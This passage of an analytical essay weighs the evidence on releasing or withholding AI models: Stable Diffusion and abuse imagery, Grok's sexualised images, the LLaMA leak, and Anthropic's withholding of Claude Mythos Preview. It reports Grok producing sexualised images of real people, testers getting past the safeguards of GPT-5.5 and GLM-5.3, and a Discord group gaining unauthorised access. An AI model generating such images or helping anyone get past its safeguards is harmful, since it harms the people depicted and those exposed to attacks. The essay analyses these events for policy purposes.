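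The foundation relied on conversations among the forum's users to find out which model had produced the images. The users overwhelmingly named one open-source tool, whose name the published report omits. The foundation's technology chief, Dan Sexton, later said that Stable Diffusion was the only AI product discussed on the forum, according to Telegraph.ng's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’*. Conversations are weaker evidence than a mark in the images, and someone who had found a way to misuse another product might have kept quiet about it. But the users also said they chose the open-source tool because hosted services blocked their requests, and they thought that trying to get round the blocks would expose them to detection. This is unusually direct evidence that the restrictions on hosted models stopped some people, many of whom then turned to the open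 one.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, written with the child-protection group Thorn, also found that people were using advances from the open-source community to make child sexual abuse imagery. Thorn wrote in a 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI that people were still making such material with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version from 2022.

The training data complicates the comparison with DALL-E 2. In December 2023 the Stanford researchers reported that a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). Some of the harm may therefore have come from what the model learned rather than from publishing its weights.

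Stability AI's next version helps to separate the effect of open access from that of the training data. The company left pornography out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released for download in autumn 2022. One user of a dark web forum complained that this made sexual images of any kind much harder to produce. Open access cannot explain that difference, since people could download both versions. An open release with cleaner data from the start might have done considerably less harm. By the time 2.0 came out, though, nobody could withdraw the earlier versions, and anyone who disliked the new one could keep using them.

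The later counts are much higher but hard to compare. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports that the foundation processed 51 web addresses with illegal AI-generated imagery of children in 2023. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 images and videos as realistic abuse, and CARE's *Online AI generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026) cites its finding that the number of videos had risen 260-fold. Even if all 8,029 items had been videos, there would have been at most about 31 before the rise, so the multiple is large partly because the starting number was small. People also had many other tools by 2025, so an evaluator can't attribute the whole increase to a release three years earlier.

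### Grok in January 2026

The 2022 comparison does not include a model that its developer keeps on its own servers but hardly restricts. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came close to this in the winter of 2025–26. Users of the social network X, which xAI owns, could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would post the result publicly.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled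 20,000 images and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images, including images of men and children. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated more than 23,000 overall. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all of these images child sexual abuse material, but the group used a wider definition that included people in swimwear or underwear. Australia's online safety regulator said in January that the images of children it had reviewed so far did not meet the country's legal threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *Global regulators crack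 down on explicit content on Elon Musk's Grok*. The larger figures for women have the same ambiguity, though legal images can also humiliate the people in them.

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, X said Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website. When Reuters reporters tested Grok privately with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests and, in a later round, 29 of 43. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the rounds about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, according to Dagens' *Reuters finds Grok still creates sexualised images despite curbs*.

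Governments reacted within days. Indonesia blocked Grok, as did Malaysia and the Philippines, which lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered the company to stop producing such images. An Amsterdam court later banned Grok from undressing people without their consent, on penalty of €100,000 a day, according to Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия*. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026).

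The main European investigations have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and had not closed it by mid-October. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them. The Commission had not decided by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had considered Grok. If so, X did not look for dangers in Grok and can hardly defend itself by saying that it saw none.

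| Release | Who could stop misuse later | Safeguards | What observers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Filtered data and blocked requests | Forum users said hosted models like it were closed to them |
| Early Stable Diffusion | Nobody | Few, and easy to remove | Users of an abuse forum discussed no other AI product |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Nobody | Pornography left out of the data | A forum user found it much harder to misuse |
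| Grok | xAI | Weak | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

The Grok case shows that a model can do great harm even when no one outside the company has its weights. Hosting a model lets the developer limit misuse, but only if it acts. When xAI did, fewer public images appeared. Hosting also makes users easier to trace. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had made child abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Stability AI could not restrict or trace the use of a copy of its model on someone's home computer.

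### The LLaMA leak and the expected flood of disinformation

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that it meant to share only with approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the web forum 4chan, and copies spread. The leak is useful to an evaluator because Meta did not choose to release LLaMA to everyone. Developers tend to publish the models they consider harmless, so a good record among published models may only show that they chose well.

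Many people expected open language models to make disinformation much worse. In 2023, for example, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues warned that people could use these models for disinformation on social media, targeted phishing emails and attacks on critical infrastructure. The 2024 elections, held in dozens of countries, were an early test of the predictions about disinformation.

The expected surge in AI-generated election misinformation did not appear. Meta said that December that AI-generated content had made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting little harm because it publishes its own models' weights, but outside researchers also doubted that AI had made much difference. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found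 that half were not meant to deceive anyone. They thought that people could have made much of the rest cheaply without AI.

Propagandists did use language models. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations and networks that year, and had seen no evidence that AI was helping them build viral audiences. OpenAI could catch these operations because they used models it hosted. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian network of fake news sites had switched to its own uncensored models, built on Meta's Llama 3. Open weights clearly helped this network, because no AI company could now watch it or cut it off, but they may not have won it any more readers.

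None of this measures the effect of the leak itself, because text can't be reliably traced to the model that wrote it and Meta deliberately released a more capable successor, Llama 2, within five months. The record is strong evidence against the prediction of a flood in 2024, but weak evidence about well-hidden campaigns or the much better models that came later.

### What open weights added

The images and the disinformation were both real, so a list of feared misuses would not have distinguished the two cases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a way to do so in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They assess marginal risk in six steps, comparing open models with both closed models and existing technology. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes how much of the harm already happens and what already limits it. The analyst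 then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found gaps in six. One, on disinformation, did not cover existing defences or show that open models added to the risk. They stress that such a study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish on its own that open models made things worse.

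They themselves worked through the case of altered sexual images. The next table sets out their main points, updated with later evidence, alongside the same steps for election disinformation.

| Step | Sexual images of real people | Election disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups targeting people they know or public figures | Governments, campaigners and people seeking advertising income |
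| Existing risk | Photoshop and simpler AI tools; one chat bot had made over 100,000 images of women by 2020 | Paid writers, old footage with false captions, edited clips |
| Existing defences | Platforms remove known images | Platforms remove fake accounts; journalists check claims |
| Evidence of added risk | Strong: people without skills can make images of a chosen person | Weak: cheaper text, little sign of larger audiences |
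| Ease of defence | Hard, since the models run on a laptop and images spread privately | Easier, since the campaign has to reach the public |
| Main uncertainty | How many people would have used other tools | How much AI-written text nobody noticed |

The cases lead to different conclusions mainly because AI removed a different obstacle in each. Suppose a propaganda campaign spends $10,000 on writing and $90,000 on fake accounts and advertising. If a language model makes the writing free, the campaign can buy about 11% more accounts and advertising. By contrast, making a fake sexual image of a colleague used to take skill or a willing accomplice, and a model that does it in seconds removes nearly all of the difficulty. The image also harms its victim even if nobody believes it is real, while a false news story has to reach people and persuade them.

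Some of the contrast may arise because some harms are easier to count than others. An analyst can look at an image of child abuse and record it as a crime, but can't classify a political comment that way without knowing whether a machine wrote it. Still, a campaign large enough to swing an election would be hard to hide from everyone looking for it.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. A new open image generator adds little to what people can already do with Stable Diffusion, but anyone judging Stable Diffusion's own release in 2022 has to compare it with the tools available then. Judgments can also become outdated. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models in finding software flaws as low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance.

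A marginal risk assessment does not show whether a developer should withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Such an assessment also cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The evidence supports a fairly firm judgement that publishing Stable Diffusion's early weights led to serious harm, and that a few months' work on the training data would probably have reduced it. OpenAI's restrictions on DALL-E 2 kept that model from adding to the harm, but they could have prevented much of the total only between April and August 2022, when people had no open model of similar quality. For LLaMA, the outcome gives little reason to think that tighter security at Meta would have spared voters much disinformation.

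### Google's regret over its chatbots

People who hold back a technology can also come to see their restraint as a mistake. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and the company had built capable chatbots by 2021. It had not opened one to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford that the company had "for sure messed up". He said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025) that Google had invested too little in computing power and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it".

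Only part of this was restraint. A company that buys too few computers because it underrates an invention has made a business mistake, and would have made it even if chatbots had been perfectly safe. Even the fear Brin describes sounds more like fear of embarrassment than of serious harm. He was also speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded, and Google's caution might now look shrewd if the public had turned against chatbots that made things up.

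ChatGPT is the closest released counterpart to the chatbots Google held back. It said dumb things, and people used it anyway. The comparison is imperfect because people went to Google for correct answers and might have been less forgiving of its mistakes than of those made by a company most of them had never heard of.

Brin was talking about Google's lost lead, much as Dario Amodei was talking about Anthropic's when he spoke of the months it gave up. Losing a lead hurts shareholders, but OpenAI gained much of what Google lost. The public lost whatever benefit people would have got from using a chatbot before November 2022, minus any harm it would have done them. Brin did not try to estimate that loss.

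## The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because attackers could use the model to break into computers. That risk was more serious than the embarrassment Google might have faced from the chatbots that Sergey Brin regretted holding back. Anthropic also predicted how soon rivals would catch up and counted the flaws that defenders found in the meantime, so outsiders can check parts of the decision against dates and numbers.

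### The decision of 7 April

Large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that attackers can use. An attacker has to find one and then build an exploit, which is code or input that uses the mistake to gain something, such as control of the machine. Until recently, few people could do either well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, described a model that could do both better than all but the most skilled people.

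Anthropic had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own developers do not know about. It reported finding thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

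Anthropic released the model only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as capable as Mythos to the public. In June it added about 150 organisations and then released Claude Fable 5, a public version with filters against dangerous requests.

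The April decision was good by the ex ante standard. Anthropic had tested the feared ability directly, on real software, whereas OpenAI had warned about some misuses of GPT-2 without testing them. Anthropic also chose an option between full release and a complete halt, letting people who could repair the flaws use the model first. Waiting for the government to act was not a promising alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that many senior US officials had insisted such a model would never appear, which left industry to deal with it.

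### Where the four months come from

The often-repeated claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, from February to June, comes from a post by Dario Amodei on X on 21 October. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Constantin reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was the Mythos delay, which he said had ended once the company had stronger safeguards against hacking.

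Four months is the longest reasonable estimate of the delay. A developer needs some time to test a finished model before selling it, and that time doesn't count as holding the model back. iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* says Anthropic had planned to release the model in February, which would make all four months a delay. Constantin says only that Anthropic had the model by February. Counting from the April announcement instead gives about two months.

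The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* raised the possibility that Anthropic was short of computing power. If Anthropic could not have run Mythos for all its customers that spring, the shortage caused part of the delay and some of the lead it lost, which an evaluator should not blame on caution.

The end of the delay is a little puzzling. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew nobody else had either. It released Fable 5 within ten days. Either it finished the remaining work quickly or it settled for weaker safeguards than it had described. Its later tests are somewhat reassuring, since simple tricks that defeated a rival's safeguards in September did not work on Claude.

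### How soon rivals caught up

In its April announcement, Anthropic said only that other developers would have similar models before long. *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026), a blog that summarised the coverage, attributes a forecast of six to 18 months to the company. On 2 June Anthropic itself wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have such models within six to 12 months.

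A rival model came close to matching Mythos Preview in about three weeks. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use through ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4% of the institute's hardest security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. AISI also tested both models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

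But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

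The research group Epoch AI had more evidence because it combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them of exploit-building. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the version of Mythos that Glasswing partners used about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The error ranges are wide, at three to 13 months for Mythos and one to five months for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had probably almost caught up in April.

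GPT-5.5 was also public in a limited sense. OpenAI ran it on its own servers and tried to block malicious requests. AISI's testers took six hours to find a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. A skilled attacker could therefore have got through, at least for a while. But most criminals are less skilled than AISI's testers, and OpenAI could cut off anyone it caught, which a developer cannot do to someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

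The Decoder thought the results suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. This is a serious objection, because OpenAI later released a somewhat weaker model on its own servers with safeguards, and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic's realistic alternative in April was the same kind of release; nobody expected it to publish the weights. But Anthropic could not have known on 7 April how OpenAI's release would turn out. The objection is stronger against the last few weeks of the delay, when GPT-5.5 had been in public use for over a month.

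Unrestricted access came with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights. The delay was also a decision to hold back a technology, though two weeks is little time to fix flaws.

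Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's own figures compare GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the two models are level on one test of finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% at building exploits and Mythos 5 scores 78.0%.

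GLM-5.3's weights came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is a little under five months, sooner than the forecast of six to 18 months. A better forecast became possible in July, when AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months. Counting from April, that lag gives a range of August to November.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said in late November that Chinese models were generally six to 12 months behind American ones. GLM-5.3 came less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, but at least six months after February, when Anthropic had the model and the public did not know it existed.

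Anthropic's mistake about timing weakens the case for refusing a general release but strengthens the case for giving defenders early access, because they had less time to make repairs.

### What defenders did with the time

Amodei credited the four months with helping many companies get ahead of AI-assisted attackers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The first detailed figures are in Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it gave a fuller account of those:

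| Open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of the reported flaws, patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic passed on to maintainers without checking, because the maintainers had asked for them. Independent security firms did nearly all the checking. Fewer than one in ten of the model's findings were false alarms, but 493 of the real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them.

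Maintainers had sent users corrections, called patches, for only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company gave three reasons. Developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the flaws were still within that period. Some developers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software also had more reports than they could handle already, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

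Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that were typical, maintainers should already have fixed most of the flaws they had heard about by early May. But the average probably covers only flaws with a finished patch, so it leaves out those taking longer to fix.

This bottleneck was foreseeable. Six days after the announcement, *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an industry veteran's view that the real problem was fixing flaws, not finding them. Anthropic had committed 25 times as much to free usage credits for the model as to donations for open-source security. Partners could use some of those credits to write patches, and many later did, but more money for maintainers at the start might have got more flaws fixed.

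The best result came from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla controls its own code and can send corrections straight to users, so it did not have to wait for an overworked volunteer to fix the flaws. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

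The security expert Bruce Schneier was much less impressed. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) calls the programme "a fantastic PR move", points out that almost nothing had been patched, and says that something about the data seemed fishy. Schneier objected most to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The company had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since a public list would help attackers, but outsiders still had to take most of the 10,000 on trust. That reason doesn't apply to flaws developers have already fixed, and Anthropic promised to publish much more about those once users had installed the patches.

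Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Three days later Epoch AI partly agreed. Among 21 organisations, recorded flaws of high or critical severity had risen to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain and might consist mainly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

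This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the model more than it supports the company's account of Glasswing. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. If public models were already nearly as good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos kept a new ability to exploit them from attackers, and other defenders lost less by going without it. It would also mean that early access to Mythos added less than the counts suggest. Companies used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic did not say how serious those were, so they can't be compared directly with the 75.

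Later figures show repairs speeding up across the industry. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that Linux developers had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur. Neither figure measures how many of the 530 reported flaws developers had repaired before attackers got a comparable model, the most important count for judging the head start. In late September, Fasano and colleagues still described Glasswing's achievement by the number of flaws found, "more than 10,000".

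### The charge of marketing

Others shared Schneier's suspicion that Anthropic was seeking publicity. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. A reader of Schneier's blog noted that the announcement had come conveniently close to Anthropic's planned sale of shares.

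Newport's rule was sensible in April, when outsiders could examine only a few flaws that developers had already fixed. By mid-June his condition was partly met. AISI had tested the model, Mozilla had used it on Firefox, and Epoch AI had reviewed the public evidence and concluded the fears were not just hype. But the total of 10,000 serious flaws still depended mostly on reports from Anthropic and its partners.

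Anthropic may still have benefited from holding the model back. Glasswing attracted a lot of attention and gave important customers a reason to try an expensive model. Once their free credits ran out, these customers would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. If the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, the delay was not a sacrifice for Anthropic, despite what Amodei says about its lead.

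### Defenders without access

The partners were a tiny share of the people who defend computers. By June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need it. Even if only 200,000 needed it, the partners made up about one in a thousand.

This is less unfair than it sounds, because the partners make software that everyone else uses. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A small company benefits from a safer version of Windows even without access to Mythos. But Microsoft won't check a program that a hospital wrote for itself fifteen years ago, and that hospital had to manage with weaker models.

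The data scientist Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the restriction had become perverse, because it kept defenders from using the most advanced model just as attackers gained open-weight models they could run unobserved. His point has some force, but GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was much weaker than GLM-5.3. AISI found that on its narrower hacking tasks GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which defenders had been able to buy since February. The restriction therefore denied defenders the chance to be much better equipped than the attackers Saxe had in mind, but it did not leave them worse equipped.

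The restriction also failed to keep out some of the people it was meant to exclude. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) reports that members of a Discord chat group gained access to the model in April. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that attackers had no access during the head start.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its scheme for giving security professionals advanced hacking capabilities with fewer blocked requests. By then anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about five weeks. For defenders who needed this access but were excluded, those weeks are the hardest part of the delay to justify, because the restriction no longer kept a comparable ability from attackers.

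### A calculation of the best delay

In July 2026, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues tried to work out in *The Oracle's Gambit* how long defenders' head start should last. They modelled the release as a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first. It can release a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over a few flaws for up to 48 weeks.

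Each side can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then do damage every week until users are protected. The attacker can also work out the flaw from a published patch and build an exploit for it.

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put an attacker's weekly chance of finding a flaw with Mythos Preview at 0.31, and of turning it into an exploit at 0.26. Together the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same arithmetic, with their figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives these times for a single flaw:

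| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's time to build an exploit | Defender's time to send out a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up, but increases the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender a week and a half ahead. (The table leaves out exploits built from patches.) This comparison is the paper's main argument, and it does not depend on the exact numbers. A model that helps both sides can leave defenders worse off as long as they have more steps to complete than attackers do.

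To choose the length of the head start, the laboratory maximises

u(W) − c × W.

W is the number of weeks that attackers have to wait, and u is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage from attacks and the cost of the defender's own work. The laboratory's loss from each week of waiting is c. With two flaws and c set at 0.05, the best head start is 24 weeks. The frequency of attacks is then 0.27, about a fifth lower than the 0.34 if everyone gets the model at once.

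No evidence supports that value of c. It means that a week's delay costs one-twentieth of the damage that a working exploit does in a week before anyone has installed the patch. If the exploit would do $10 million of damage, the delay costs $500,000 a week, which seems very low for a company selling one of the world's best models. But the real Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, and exploits for many of them could do far more damage than two exploits would, which would make one-twentieth of the damage a larger sum. Landolt and colleagues chose 0.05 from the middle of a range in which the best delay is neither zero nor the whole period, and they say that the length depends on this choice. Some delay was better than immediate release at every cost they examined for Mythos, but the best delay was shorter when the cost was higher.

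Landolt and colleagues got the success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, among them a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results and the developers' own reports. When they varied the estimates to reflect disagreement among the five, a head start was the best policy for Mythos in 95% of the simulations. Five characters played by one model are likely to share its mistakes, which makes that figure less reassuring. The rates would be more convincing if someone had timed real teams as they found and patched flaws.

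The best head start also depends on the number of flaws. With one flaw, the median was 12 weeks, half the figure for two. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, so it can't show the best head start for thousands. It also leaves out the work of checking and reporting flaws, which was delaying defenders in May.

Its biggest omission is other developers. In the game, attackers are stuck with Claude Opus 4.6 until the laboratory lets them have Mythos. In reality they could turn to a rival's model, so the 168 days need to be compared with what rivals did:

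| Counted from 7 April 2026 | Days |
|---|---|
| AISI reports that GPT-5.5 performs about as well | 23 |
| Anthropic publishes its first detailed count of repairs | 45 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 63 |
| Best head start in the game, with one flaw | 84 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 143 |
| Best head start in the game, with two flaws | 168 |

Anthropic's restriction looks much too short if the June releases ended the head start. If Fable 5's filters worked, however, attackers still lacked most of what made Mythos dangerous, and the head start lasted until late August, about 25 days short of the game's recommended length for two flaws. Waiting longer would not have extended it, because Z.ai's decision ended it. Partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, so their head start was somewhat longer than the 143 days counted from that date.

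A more practical deadline is about 26 June. If users take nine weeks to install a patch, as the game assumes, only patches released by then would have reached nearly everyone before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. For most of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, that left maintainers about five weeks to release a patch.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attacks led to break-ins and disrupted organisations' work. In December the agency warned more broadly about future attacks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability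 demands a response* (2026).

The timing seems to support Anthropic. GPT-5.5 had been public since April with safeguards, but the NCSC dated the rise from September, just after GLM-5.3's weights were released without effective safeguards. This is the pattern to expect if unrestricted access makes the difference. But free programs that automate break-ins, such as Artex and Cairn, also appeared in 2026, and criminals may have needed some months to learn to use them. The NCSC did not single out GLM-5.3, and its mention of resold access suggests that some attackers used hosted models.

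The methods fit Anthropic's warning less well. Anthropic had feared a flood of attacks through newly discovered flaws, but according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using neither new flaws nor known, unpatched ones. They looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords, much as criminals did before, but faster. The NCSC's annual report three weeks earlier had also found that the surge in discovered vulnerabilities had not yet led to a matching rise in their exploitation.

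These attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether Glasswing worked. A patch for Firefox doesn't protect a company whose administrator uses a weak password. If attackers never tried to exploit new flaws because guessing passwords was easier, someone who thought in April that Glasswing had an even chance of preventing a wave of attacks through such flaws should still think so. Some attackers, such as government spies, may also have tried to exploit new flaws without anyone noticing.

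The autumn attacks are better evidence about what attackers would have done with Mythos itself. They show that many attackers will quickly adopt a cheap AI tool when nobody can cut them off, and that some will get hosted models through illegal resellers. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the rise would probably have begun months earlier and might have included harder attacks than guessing passwords. A hosted release with the safeguards available in April would have been much less dangerous, and GPT-5.5 is the best guide to its effects. The NCSC's dates don't suggest that GPT-5.5 caused a comparable rise between April and September. The harm Anthropic avoided by not offering such a hosted release was therefore probably modest, unless Mythos Preview's greater skill at building exploits would have made a large difference.

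## The suspensions of June 2026 and the records a judgement needs

Two months after Anthropic announced it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, the US government restricted the company's next two models and explained very little in public.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for defensive security work.

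Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

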